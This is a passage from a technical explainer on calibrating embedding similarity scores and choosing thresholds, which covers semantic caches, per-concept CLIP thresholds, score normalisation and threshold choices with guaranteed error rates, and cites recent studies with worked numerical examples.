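Here $n_k$ of the $N$ pairs fall in bin $k$, and $\bar y_k$ and $\bar g_k$ are their average label and average score.

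A low ECE doesn't guarantee a useful score. Giving all ten pairs a score of 0.4, the base rate, produces an ECE of zero but doesn't distinguish any pair from another. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) ranked 21 models on a measure related to the ECE, and a dummy model that always predicted the average came first.

In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) prefer the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. It rises with both bad calibration and poor separation, so lower is better. For the ten pairs, it is 0.24 for the constant and 0.14 for the sigmoid. In almost 2,000 experiments with classifiers, smooth maps beat step functions by this measure. For yes-or-no problems, beta calibration and a version of Platt scaling were among the three best methods on average. Calibration consistently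 improved image classifiers but hardly improved classical models on tables of data.

Manokhin and Grønhaug found that beta calibration lowered the log-loss in 67.1% of cases and Platt scaling in only 49.8%, while isotonic regression raised it slightly on average. Part of the harm may have come from holding out calibration data, which left less for training the models. Both studies also started from outputs that were already meant to be probabilities, so calibration had less room to improve them than it has with a raw cosine, which isn't meant to be one.

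### Six text encoders on one scale

Tacheny applied all three maps to the six text encoders whose scores differed so much at the start. He fitted each map separately for each encoder on 5,749 rated sentence pairs, then tested it on the same 1,379 pairs as before. A rating of at least 0.8 again counted as a real match. The ranges in the table cover the three maps.

| Encoder | Raw cosines of 0.8 or more | ECE, raw | ECE, calibrated | Precision at 0.8, raw | Precision at 0.8, calibrated |
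| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 0.042 | 0.038–0.039 | 73.4% | 78.9–80.6% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 26.1% | 0.087 | 0.014–0.018 | 67.2% | 78.9–83.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 26.9% | 0.084 | 0.024–0.026 | 63.9% | 84.9–85.0% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 0.220 | 0.022–0.025 | 52.3% | 83.1–84.9% |
| e5-base | 82.6% | 0.354 | 0.013–0.017 | 29.6% | 83.1–85.9% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 0.359 | 0.021–0.022 | 29.0% | 78.9–82.8% |

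People gave pairs with a raw cosine near 0.8 an average rating of 0.70 to 0.76 for the first three encoders in the table, but about 0.2 for e5-base and gte-base. Calibration narrowed the range of precision at a threshold of 0.8 from 29–73% to 79–86%.

The choice of map mattered only near the top of the scale. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the sigmoid can't exceed $g(1)$. No test pair's sigmoid-calibrated score reached 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would reject every test pair, even though people gave many pairs the highest rating. Tacheny recommends beta calibration or isotonic regression for thresholds above 0.85.

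Calibration also reduced the average difference between two encoders' scores for the same pair from 0.181 to between 0.073 and 0.078. The difference can't fall to zero, because any two of the encoders rank two pairs in opposite orders in 8% to 15% of the possible comparisons, and an increasing map can't reverse an order.

A calibrated score of 0.8 means that people would rate such pairs 0.8 on average. This average isn't the probability that a pair matches, and Tacheny warns against reading it as the probability that a cached answer is correct.

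The scale also depends on who did the rating and how. Tacheny applied the same maps, without refitting, to two datasets whose raters had judged how related two sentences were, using different instructions. Calibrated scores were too low for every encoder, with an ECE between 0.064 and 0.140. For all-mpnet, calibration raised the ECE on one of the datasets from 0.041 to about 0.11, while for e5-base it still lowered the ECE from 0.252 to below 0.10. The sentences also differed, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the instructions.

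The encoders' scores nevertheless stayed comparable. On the two new datasets, the average difference between them fell from 0.169 and 0.232 to between 0.074 and 0.085. Someone replacing one encoder with another could therefore use old ratings to transfer the threshold, but would need ratings from their own task to interpret it.

### A sigmoid for long descriptions

A calibration map fitted without human ratings can also bring scores closer to human judgement. In *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image–Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models*, Gambetti and Han (2026) used JinaCLIP, an encoder that accepts long texts, to score photographs against descriptions of about 134 words. They fitted a sigmoid to distinguish true pairs from mismatched pairs that scored high. About 51 people then rated how well the description matched the photograph in each of 25 test pairs.

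Calibration reduced the average difference between the score and the mean rating from 0.32 for the raw cosine to 0.08. The calibrated scores still tended to be too high at the low end and too low at the high end. The line that best predicted the ratings was −0.21 plus 1.38 times the calibrated score, so a score of 0.3 corresponded to a rating of 0.20 and a score of 0.8 to a rating of 0.89. Stretching the raw scores to run from 0 to 1 gave an average error of 0.11 and no significant offset. Twenty of the 25 pairs were either true pairs or random mismatches, so the test provides little evidence about borderline cases, which are the ones a threshold is needed for.

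Gambetti and Han also trained an extra layer on top of the encoders. This layer nearly closed the modality gap, but the average error was 0.18 to 0.20, and the correlation with the ratings fell from 0.93 to between 0.65 and 0.82. For these pairs, adjusting the score worked better than adjusting the embeddings.

### From costs to a threshold

Once a score is the probability $p$ of a match, the costs of the two errors determine the threshold. Let a wrong acceptance cost $C_{FP}$ and a missed match cost $C_{FN}$. Accepting the pair has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and rejecting it has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Accepting is at least as cheap when

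$$p\ \ge\ \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a wrong answer from a cache does four times as much harm as an unnecessary call to the language model, the threshold is a probability of 4/5, or 0.8. On the sigmoid fitted to the ten pairs, that corresponds to a cosine of 0.60. If a missed match does four times as much harm as a false one, the threshold is 0.2, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.35.

Many developers instead choose the threshold with the highest F1, a single number that combines precision and the true positive rate. With $TP$ for the number of matches accepted, $FP$ for wrong acceptances and $FN$ for missed matches,

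$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

On the ten pairs, the two methods can disagree:

| Threshold | Wrong acceptances | Missed matches | F1 | Cost if wrong acceptances count four times | Cost if missed matches count four times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.35 | 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 8 | 2 |

F1 is highest at 0.35, which gives the highest weighted error of the three thresholds if a wrong acceptance counts four times as much as a missed match. F1 tends to favour low thresholds in general. Its denominator is the number of accepted pairs plus the number of real matches. Accepting one more pair, with probability $p$ of being a match, adds 1 to the denominator and an average of $2p$ to the numerator, so F1 rises only if $2p$ is greater than the current F1. The probability threshold that maximises F1 is therefore half the highest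 F1 the system can reach, which is never more than 0.5. Maximising F1 amounts to assuming that a missed match is at least as bad as a wrong acceptance, and the lower the highest F1, the more weight this assumption gives to missed matches.

That assumption is strange for a cache, where a wrong answer usually does more harm than an extra model call. *MeanCache* (Gill, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) chooses its threshold by maximising an F-score, one of a family of measures that includes F1. The system varies the threshold on each user's device, combines the results across users, and learns from cases where a user rejects the stored answer and forces a new call. Some other F-scores give precision more weight, which raises the threshold, but that weight is only an indirect way to express how much more harm a wrong answer does than an extra call.

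### The base rate

A threshold that works well on a balanced test set can fail in use without any change in the encoder. Suppose it has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05, and the system checks 10,000 pairs:

| Base rate | Matches accepted | Non-matches accepted | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
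| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 500 | 2% |

After calibration, Tacheny measured precision on a test set in which 24.5% of the pairs were real matches. If the true-positive and false-positive rates stayed the same, a precision of 83% on that set would fall to about 13% in a collection where one pair in a hundred is a match.

Calibrated probabilities shift with the base rate too. If the scores of matches and of non-matches keep their distributions, moving from a base rate of one half to one in a hundred divides every pair's odds of being a match by 99. A probability of 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 1 to 11, or about 8%. As with SigLIP's bias, the correction for Platt scaling is a shift in $b$, here a drop of about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 99. In the zebra example, this raises the cosine at which the probability reaches 0.8 from 0.219 to 0.250. The correction requires only an estimate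 of the new base rate, which takes much less work than labelling a new calibration set. But it fails if the non-matches become harder to tell from matches, for example because the new collection holds many texts on the same subject.

### What an increasing map can't change

A strictly increasing map preserves the ranking of scores, so thresholds on the calibrated score give the same combinations of true and false positive rates as thresholds on the raw cosine. Calibration makes it easier to find the right threshold and to keep it when the encoder changes, but it can't rank a match above a non-match that has a higher raw score. A single map for the whole encoder also can't correct differences between concepts or between stored items, which need their own maps or thresholds.

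Isotonic regression can even reduce the choice of useful thresholds, because it can give different raw scores the same calibrated value. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) notes that these ties can disturb a ranking when the calibration set is small. On the ten pairs, they leave only three sets to accept: A and B, A to F, or all ten. AUROC still rises from 0.875 to 0.917 if a tie counts as half a win, because C no longer scores above D. This gain comes only from how ties are counted, since C and D now have to pass or fail together.

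### Ranking well and caching badly

Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* that developers use the wrong measure to choose models for caches. They tested nine retrievers, which are encoders that find candidates by cosine similarity, and ten rerankers, which are slower models that rescore the candidates. The test set had 74,265 sentence pairs, 45% of which were matches. Most of the team works at Redis, which sells a semantic cache called LangCache, and seven of the 19 models are Redis's own.

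The conventional measure, PR-AUC, is the area under the curve of precision against the true positive rate, calculated from the score a model gives each query's labelled partner. Baral and colleagues propose a measure closer to what a cache does. For each query, the retriever finds 50 candidates, and the cache serves the top one if its score reaches the threshold. The new measure is the area under the curve of precision against the hit rate, which is the share of queries that get a stored answer.

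Even a perfect model can't reach 1 on this measure. Its precision is 1 until the hit rate reaches the base rate $\pi$. Every hit beyond that point is wrong, so precision falls to $\pi$ divided by the hit rate. The area is then $\pi(1-\ln\pi)$, or 0.81 for a base rate of 0.45.

The reranker figures in the table are averages over the nine retrievers. The "yes-or-no" rerankers learned to classify each pair separately, and the contrastive reranker learned to score true pairs above others.

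| Model | PR-AUC | Precision against hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LangCache-Embed-v3 (retriever alone) | 0.833 | 0.445 |
| LangCache reranker v1, contrastive | 0.824 | 0.353 |
| LangCache reranker v1, yes-or-no | 0.816 | 0.290 |
| LangCache reranker v2, yes-or-no | 0.748 | 0.171 |
| GTE-Reranker | 0.712 | 0.390 |
| ColBERTv2.0 | 0.515 | 0.403 |

ColBERTv2.0 had the lowest PR-AUC of the ten rerankers but the best result on the new measure. The yes-or-no rerankers ranked well but performed worst in use. Only ColBERTv2.0 and GTE-Reranker beat the retrievers' average of 0.383, and with 50 candidates no reranker improved on the best retriever. The best retriever is a Redis model, but so are the worst rerankers, so the results don't simply favour the company's products.

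Baral and colleagues' measure depends only on the order of the top candidates' scores, so squeezing the scores into a narrow band doesn't change it as long as they remain distinct. When the researchers applied Platt scaling and a similar one-parameter map to four rerankers, the area changed by 0.000. This makes it hard to accept their explanation that the failures come from where a model's scores sit on the scale, for example in a band from 0 to 0.3.

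The new measure captures a different kind of ranking, in which a model has to put the right candidate first among 50 and its top scores have to be comparable across queries. The effect of the number of candidates supports this reading. With the best retriever and two candidates per query, the first yes-or-no reranker reached 0.435, close to the retriever's 0.445. With 50 candidates, and so more chances for a wrong one to score highest, the reranker fell to 0.337.

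The labels may also account for part of the gap. A hit counts as correct only if the top candidate is the query's labelled partner. If the cache holds two good paraphrases of a question, serving the unlabelled one counts as an error, even though the user would get a suitable answer.

The same rule may make ColBERTv2.0 look better than it is. Its final score is a softmax over the 50 candidates, so it depends on how far a candidate scores above the others. Suppose one query's two best candidates score 0.80 and 0.79, and another's score 0.75 and 0.40. With a temperature of 0.1 and no other candidates, the softmax gives the top candidates 0.52 and 0.97, which reverses their order. An increasing function applied to each score separately would keep the order. The softmax helps when a close second score means the top candidate is more likely to be wrong, but it also lowers the score of a correct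 answer when another candidate is equally correct.

Adding this softmax to the two yes-or-no rerankers raised their results from 0.290 to 0.344 and from 0.171 to 0.267, so comparing candidates seems to help. Replacing ColBERTv2.0's softmax with a sigmoid cut its result from 0.403 to 0.020, but this is weaker evidence because rounding probably explains much of the drop. ColBERTv2.0's raw scores are sums over many tokens, and a sigmoid rounds large sums to 1. Tied scores earn no credit on this measure, which is why the ColBERT models got 0.000 with a single candidate, for which the softmax is always 1.

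The study gives cache builders a good reason to test a model on the candidates it would actually serve. It doesn't show whether a preset threshold such as 0.8 suits that model, because its measure ignores rescaling and would be the same whether 0.8 accepted every query or none. Choosing a threshold still requires calibration, preferably on each query's top candidate from a cache of realistic size. A calibration map fitted to ready-made pairs wouldn't account for the high-scoring wrong candidates that turn up in a search through thousands of stored questions.

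## How is a threshold set for each concept separately?

Baseline similarity scores differ between concepts, so a detector for several concepts needs either a separate threshold for each one or adjusted scores that let one threshold work for all. Storing separate thresholds is easy. Stable Diffusion's image filter keeps a list of 17, as the public code in Hugging Face's *safety checker* shows. Finding good values is harder, because each concept needs its own evidence.

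In an invented example, 1,000 of 8,000 street photographs show snow. Photographs with snow have an average cosine similarity of 0.27 with the word "snow", and those without average 0.19. Scores in each group are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02. These numbers are close to those implied by a real test on driving images, described below. The system has to decide whether a photograph that scores 0.25 shows snow.

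### With labelled examples

If people have labelled some photographs, finding a threshold is a simple search. Score the photographs against the concept's text, sort them, try a threshold between each pair of neighbouring scores, and keep the cheapest:

$$\tau_c=\arg\min_{\tau}\big[C_{FP}\,FP_c(\tau)+C_{FN}\,FN_c(\tau)\big]$$

where $FP_c$ and $FN_c$ are the numbers of wrong acceptances and missed matches for concept $c$. For snow, equal costs put the threshold at 0.240. If a wrong acceptance costs four times as much as a missed match, the threshold rises to 0.247. The photograph that scored 0.25 passes either way.

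Many developers instead choose the threshold that maximises F1 for each concept, a method called SCut. *On the Thresholding Strategy for Infrequent Labels in Multi-label Classification* (Lin and Lin, 2023) describes a version of SCut that splits the labelled data into several parts, finds the best threshold on each part with a classifier trained on the others, and averages these thresholds. If the goal is to maximise an F1 computed from the pooled counts of all concepts, the best threshold for one concept depends on the thresholds for the others. *DRAGON* (2026), which assigns topics to software repositories, therefore adjusts one threshold at a time while holding the rest fixed.

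A cheaper rule needs only $\pi_c$, the share of photographs that show the concept, which a random sample can estimate. If $F_c$ is the distribution of the concept's scores, the threshold is

$$\tau_c=F_c^{-1}(1-\pi_c)$$

so the system accepts as many photographs as there are real matches. For snow, this gives about 0.238.

A threshold that accepts the right number of photographs can still accept the wrong ones. In *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models*, Kim, Kwon and Uh (2024) used CLIP to detect attributes in photographs of celebrities' faces, and for each attribute accepted exactly as many faces as had it. The average F1 was 0.575. F1 equals precision when the numbers of accepted and real matches are equal, so on average more than 40% of the accepted faces lacked the attribute. Subtracting the mean image and text embeddings raised F1 to 0.616. Each attribute's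 threshold already corrected for its baseline, so this gain must come from changes that differ between images, such as lower scores for faces that match every attribute's text.

The main weakness of labelled thresholds is the number of matches they require. A true positive rate $r$ measured on $n$ matches has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

With 20 matches and a measured rate of 0.9, the standard error is 0.067, which gives a margin of about ±0.13 at 95% confidence. The exact interval is lopsided, from 0.68 to 0.99, because no rate can exceed 1. Reducing the margin to ±0.05 takes about 140 matches per concept, or 78,400 for a vocabulary of 560 concepts like that of OODConceptBench.

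This calculation also assumes that the threshold was chosen before seeing the 20 matches. A threshold chosen on those same matches looks better than it is, because the search favors thresholds that happen to fit them by chance. *A simple plug-in bagging ensemble based on threshold-moving* avoids tuning on small datasets partly because of this "winner's curse".

### Rare concepts and F1

F1 can favour absurdly low thresholds when the scores carry little information. If a detector accepts $k$ of $n$ images at random and the base rate is $b$, its expected F1 is

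$$\frac{2kb}{nb+k}$$

This grows with $k$, so the best choice is to accept everything, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. For a concept in 1% of images, accepting everything gives an F1 of about 0.02, and rejecting everything gives 0. The scores for some CLIP concepts are close to uninformative. When Kazmierczak and colleagues compared images with and without a concept, the images without it had the higher average score in 40–50% of cases.

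A useful score can fail in the same way if the labelled set contains too few matches. Lin and Lin point out that F1 is zero whenever the detector accepts no real match. Suppose a validation set of 1,000 photographs has a single match, which ranks 300th. Any threshold that excludes the match gives an F1 of 0, while accepting the top 300 photographs gives 2/301, or about 0.007. The search therefore picks the lower threshold, and the detector will label about 30% of new photographs with a concept that almost none of them show.

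An older remedy, the FBR heuristic, sets a minimum F1. If no threshold reaches that minimum, it uses the highest score in the validation set as the threshold. Lin and Lin argue for using the highest score among the non-matches instead. The two thresholds are the same if a non-match has the highest score, but if matches score highest, the older rule rejects them too.

Pooling the counts also helps, because the 299 false acceptances then count against the whole system. Lin and Lin use pooling in a method that optimises both the average of the labels' F1 scores and the pooled F1. These two measures can move in opposite directions. In *Detecting experimental techniques and selecting relevant documents for protein-protein interactions*, tuning a separate threshold for F1 on each class raised the average F1 across classes but significantly lowered the pooled F1, because the small gains on very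 small classes came with many false positives.

### Pulling a threshold towards the pooled one

With few examples, a compromise between the concept's own threshold $\tau_c$ and a threshold $\tau_{\text{pool}}$ fitted to all concepts together is usually better than either. Statisticians call this shrinkage. With $n_c$ matches for the concept,

$$\tilde\tau_c=\frac{n_c\,\tau_c+m\,\tau_{\text{pool}}}{n_c+m},\qquad m=\frac{v}{B}$$

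Here $B$ is the variance of the ideal thresholds across concepts, and $v/n_c$ is the sampling variance of a threshold estimated from $n_c$ matches.

Suppose each threshold should accept 90% of its concept's matches. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, a threshold estimated from 20 matches has a standard error of about 0.0076, which makes $v$ about 0.0012. If the ideal thresholds also vary across concepts with a standard deviation of 0.02, $m$ is about 3. The concept's own estimate then gets 87% of the weight with 20 matches and 40% with two. With five matches, combining the concept's own estimate of 0.26 with a pooled threshold of 0.22 gives 0.245.

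Shrinkage sets a poor threshold for a concept with an unusual baseline, because it pulls the threshold towards those of concepts whose scores fall in a different range. It is safer to measure each concept's baseline separately and pool only the margin above it. Measuring a baseline doesn't require any examples of the concept.

### With background images only

The z-score uses a set of images that don't show the concept. Score them all against the concept's text, and take the mean $\mu_c$, which is the concept baseline, and the standard deviation $\sigma_c$. A new image with a score of $s$ then gets

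$$z_c=\frac{s-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

*When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024) standardises CLIP's similarity to each class name in this way to detect anomalies, with the sign reversed so that a poor match scores high. The snow photograph has a z-score of (0.25 − 0.19)/0.02 = 3. With a shared threshold of 2.5, the system accepts it. The table applies the same threshold to snow and to the invented zebra and furniture scores from earlier:

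| | Snow | Zebra | Furniture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score when absent (baseline) | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Average score when present | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Cosine at a z-score of 2.5 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| False positive rate | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| True positive rate | 93% | 69% | 69% |

The z-score makes the false positive rates equal across concepts, but the true positive rates still differ because how far the matches score above the background images can't be measured from the background images alone.

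The 0.6% also depends on the scores being normally distributed. The percentile method avoids this assumption by setting the threshold at the score that a chosen share of background images exceed, as Luo and colleagues did for a whole vocabulary at once. It needs more images, because only the highest scores determine the threshold. For a false positive rate of 1%, 5,000 background images leave 50 above the threshold, but 200 leave two.

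Both methods fail if the background contains the concept. If 10% of the supposedly snow-free photographs show snow, the mean cosine of the background rises to 0.198 and the standard deviation to 0.031. A z-score of 2.5 then corresponds to a cosine of 0.276, and the true positive rate drops from 93% to 38%. The percentile method does even worse, because the highest-scoring background photographs are the ones with snow. A threshold meant to accept 0.6% of the background is then 0.30, which gives a true positive rate of only 6%.

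*VIRO* (2026) illustrates the problem. The system finds the object a phrase describes or reports that it is absent. To set its thresholds, it takes five images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and crops them to the object. For each label, it scores every crop by comparing the label with other labels, then sets the threshold at the score that the top 10% of crops reach. But about 120 of the classes are dog breeds, so about 12% of the crops show dogs. Even if every dog outscored everything else, the threshold for "dog" would reject a sixth of them. For an object missing from ImageNet, the same rule gives a false positive rate of 10%. A rate that high is acceptable in *VIRO* because an object detector has already picked out the candidate regions. The system's overall accuracy barely changed with other percentages.

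### The older version in speaker verification

Speaker verification systems decide whether a recording matches an enrolled voice, and they have long standardised scores in this way. *Identities, Not Pairs* (2026) cites work by Auckenthaler and colleagues from 2000. The background set is a cohort of recordings from other speakers. Z-norm scores the enrolled voice $e$ against the cohort and uses the resulting mean and standard deviation, which corresponds to the z-score for a concept. T-norm does the same for the test recording $t$. For images, T-norm would mean standardising a photograph's scores across many texts, which corrects for photographs that score high with everything. S-norm averages the two:

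$$s'=\frac12\left(\frac{s-\mu_e}{\sigma_e}+\frac{s-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right)$$

Cohort scores are rarely normally distributed, as *Privacy-Preserving Speaker Recognition with Cohort Score Normalisation* (2019) notes. An adaptive version of cohort score normalisation therefore computes the means and standard deviations from only the highest cohort scores, which come from the speakers easiest to confuse with the voice in question.

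Whether this helps depends on how much the speakers' baselines differ. In *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (2026), Z-norm, T-norm and S-norm each raised the rate of correct identifications by roughly 4 percentage points on one collection, at a false alarm rate of 1%. On a second, synthetic collection, normalisation only added noise, because the uniform recording conditions left little to correct and the cohort sounded quite different from the test audio.

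### With a second prompt

Without a suitable background set, a developer can compare the concept's text $t_c$ with a neutral text $t_0$, such as "a photo":

$$d_c(x)=x\cdot t_c-x\cdot t_0$$

If the snow photograph scores 0.21 with "a photo", the difference is 0.04. The subtraction removes anything that raises the image's score with both texts, but it doesn't remove the differences between concept baselines. If images without zebras or furniture average 0.20 with "a photo", the average difference is −0.02 for "zebra" and 0.04 for "furniture". These averages are 0.06 apart, the same as before the subtraction.

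*Query-Time Calibration of CLIP Features for Open-Vocabulary 3D Segmentation* (2026) therefore adjusts the baseline first. The system marks the parts of a 3D scene that match a word. For each word, it averages the 1,000 highest scores in the scene and subtracts half of that average from every score. It does the same for a bank of neutral reference words, then subtracts the highest reference score from the query's score. One threshold then works for every query in a dataset. Subtracting half the average is a compromise, because words for objects in the scene also have high averages and lose part of their advantage.

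An opposite prompt can cancel more of the baseline than a neutral one if it describes the same kind of scene, as "dry road" does for snow on a street. A two-way softmax turns the two scores into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x\cdot t_c-x\cdot t_o)/T}}$$

where $t_o$ is the opposite text and $T$ a temperature. If the photograph scores 0.25 for snow and 0.22 for "dry road", $p$ is 0.95 at a temperature of 0.01. *NOVA* (2026) uses this approach to find unusual events in video. It compares each frame with several prompts for an anomaly and several for normal scenes, and averages the most similar half on each side to reduce the effect of any one wording.

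The result only compares two descriptions, so it isn't the probability of snow. A photograph of a kitchen fits neither description, but a chance difference of 0.03 in its scores would still give 0.95. Many concepts, such as zebra, have no natural opposite. Using other concepts as rivals is also a problem, because an image can show several at once. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) found that CLIP responded to an average of about one object per COCO photograph, while the photographs contained an average of 2.9. Further training raised CLIP's average to 3.4.

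### From the shape of the scores

If enough images show the concept, the scores of an unlabelled collection may form two humps. A mixture model fits one bell curve to each hump:

$$f(s)=a_1e^{-\frac12\left(\frac{s-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}\right)^2}+a_2e^{-\frac12\left(\frac{s-\mu_2}{\sigma_2}\right)^2}$$

The threshold is the point between the two means where the curves cross. If the fit is right, an image with that score is as likely to match as not, so this is also the threshold to use when a false match and a missed match are equally bad. For snow it is 0.240, the same value that the labelled search found.

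Rigoll, Adolph and colleagues ran an early test of this method in *CLIPping the Limits* (2024), using 8,012 driving images, with about 1,000 each showing snow, fog, rain and night. They used CLIP to score the images against each word, sorted the scores into 100 bins and fitted the two curves without using the labels. They then used the labels to find the threshold with the highest F1. The table converts their distances to cosines.

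| | Snow | Fog | Rain | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold found without labels | 0.245 | 0.243 | 0.260 | 0.221 |
| Images accepted | 902 | 1,384 | 442 | 983 |
| Precision | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| True positive rate | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| F1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Threshold with the highest F1 | 0.240 | 0.260 | 0.246 | 0.221 |
| Highest F1 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

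The method worked almost perfectly for snow and night, but it set the threshold too low for fog and too high for rain. The scores of rain images overlap heavily with those of other images, which makes two humps hard to find. The crossing point should minimise the total number of errors, but the method's threshold for rain produced 716 errors, while the threshold with the highest F1 produced only about 606. The difference between minimising total errors and maximising F1 therefore doesn't explain the result for rain.

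The thresholds found without labels were on average 0.009 from the best ones. A single threshold of 0.242 for all four words would have been 0.011 away on average. Errors in the fit therefore cancelled most of the benefit of separate thresholds, though four words are too few to show whether this holds generally. However, finding the 0.242 would have required labels.

When the two-curve fit is poor, Rigoll and colleagues fit a single bell curve and put the threshold two standard deviations above the mean. For a normal distribution, this accepts about 2.3% of the images, regardless of how many match. They used this fallback for "traffic light" and checked it by labelling the 1,000 highest-scoring images. Their figures imply that roughly 650 of these showed a traffic light, but the threshold accepted little more than a third of those. The two-curve fit can also separate the wrong groups, such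 as day and night images instead of images with and without the concept.

A related method is to look for a plateau, a range in which raising the threshold hardly changes the number of accepted images. In the snow collection, a threshold of 0.22 accepts about 1,460 photographs, 0.23 about 1,140, 0.24 about 980, 0.25 about 850 and 0.26 about 690. The count falls most slowly between 0.24 and 0.25, which suggests a threshold of about 0.245. Even with well-separated groups, the count still falls in this range, just more gently. With the same means and standard deviations, this gentler slope disappears when fewer than about one photograph in 74 shows snow.

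In *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software*, Talukder, Alam and Azim (2026) use a different kind of plateau to set a threshold for each encoder. They compared 184 functions from household appliance control software to find code that one product could reuse from another. Each pair goes through four automatic checks, including whether the functions share hardware and have the same number of inputs. For each encoder, they count the pairs that pass the checks and reach the similarity threshold, then choose the highest threshold that keeps this count at its maximum. Across eight encoders, the thresholds ranged from 0.528 to 0.915.

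By Talukder and colleagues' own formula, the count of pairs can never rise as the threshold increases, because a higher threshold can only remove pairs. They nevertheless describe a count that rises, levels off and then falls. Because the count never rises, the chosen threshold is the lowest score among the pairs that pass the checks, apart from a small rounding error. It therefore depends on a single pair, and only 8 to 23 pairs passed for each encoder. Only 128 of the 4,815 pairs above the thresholds passed the checks, so a score above the threshold was weak evidence by itself. The procedure could work for individual concepts if each had a similar automatic check.

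### When one shared threshold is better

Setting a separate threshold for each concept avoids the error from ignoring real differences between concepts, but it adds sampling error. With the variances from the shrinkage formula, a separate threshold has a smaller expected squared error than a shared one when the number of matches $n_c$ is greater than $v/B$. In the example with a 90% target, this takes three or four matches if ideal thresholds vary by 0.02 across concepts, and about 47 if they vary by only 0.005.

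Like the zebra and furniture scores, raw CLIP scores usually vary too much between concepts for a shared threshold. *Negation Through Affirmation* (2026) fitted a shared threshold to 300,000 captioned web images, using labels from an object detector, and got 0.215 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.147 for a version trained on other data. The fitted value also depends on the sample, since an unbalanced set of 20,000 images gave 0.234. *CLOSP* (2025), a model for satellite images, avoids labels by using the average of all scores across 12 land types as its single threshold. If the scores are roughly symmetric, this accepts about half of all image-label pairs, however many are real matches.

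A shared threshold makes more sense for a classifier trained on labelled examples of every concept, because its outputs are already close to a common scale. In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) compared shared and separate thresholds on a classifier that detects 19 values, such as security and achievement, in sentences. A shared threshold gave an average F1 of 0.335, and separate F1 thresholds gave 0.338, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. They had 14,904 sentences for setting the thresholds, so a shortage of data probably wasn't the main reason separate thresholds helped so little.

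Separate thresholds may help more when a classifier is given few or no labelled examples. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) compared one threshold, tuned on 200 examples, with separate thresholds tuned on the test data. The separate thresholds raised the pooled F1 by 3 to 11 points. This gain is an upper limit, because thresholds tuned on the test data fit chance patterns in it as well as real differences between labels.

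## Can a threshold come with a guaranteed error rate?

A developer can guarantee a threshold's error rate by testing it on labelled pairs and leaving a margin for sampling error, as long as future pairs resemble the labelled ones. The developer also has to specify which error rate the guarantee covers. If a cache answers 20% of its queries and 5% of those answers are wrong, the error rate is 5% of accepted pairs but 1% of all queries.

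### No errors in 300 accepted pairs

Suppose a person checks 300 random pairs that a threshold accepts and finds no errors. If the true error rate among accepted pairs is $p$, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

If the error rate were above 1%, a sample of 300 pairs would contain no errors less than 5% of the time, so a developer who finds none can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. For error-free samples of other sizes, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of pairs. One error among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the developer would need 473 pairs with only one error to bring it back under 1%.

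This calculation covers one threshold chosen in advance. A developer who tests 20 thresholds and keeps the lowest one that passes has up to 20 chances to accept a bad threshold by luck. Testing each at 99.75% confidence limits the total risk to 5%, but each threshold then needs almost 600 clean pairs. The developer needs fewer pairs if they start with the strictest threshold, lower it step by step, test each at 95% confidence and stop at the first failure. The chosen threshold can then be too low only if the first one that is too low passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

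Both procedures are forms of Learn Then Test, a method from Angelopoulos and colleagues. *Faster Block-Diffusion Serving with Distribution-Free Risk Guarantees* (2026), which uses it to choose settings for a language-model server, writes the guarantee as

$$\Pr(\text{some accepted setting }\lambda\text{ has }R(\lambda)>\alpha)\le\delta$$

where $R(\lambda)$ is the true error rate of a setting, $\alpha$ is the target and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of missing it, 5% in the example.

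### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control needs fewer labels but makes a weaker promise. Take $n$ labelled queries and let $k(\tau)$ be the number that would get a wrong stored answer at threshold $\tau$. Raising the threshold can only lower this count. The method picks the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{k(\tau)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

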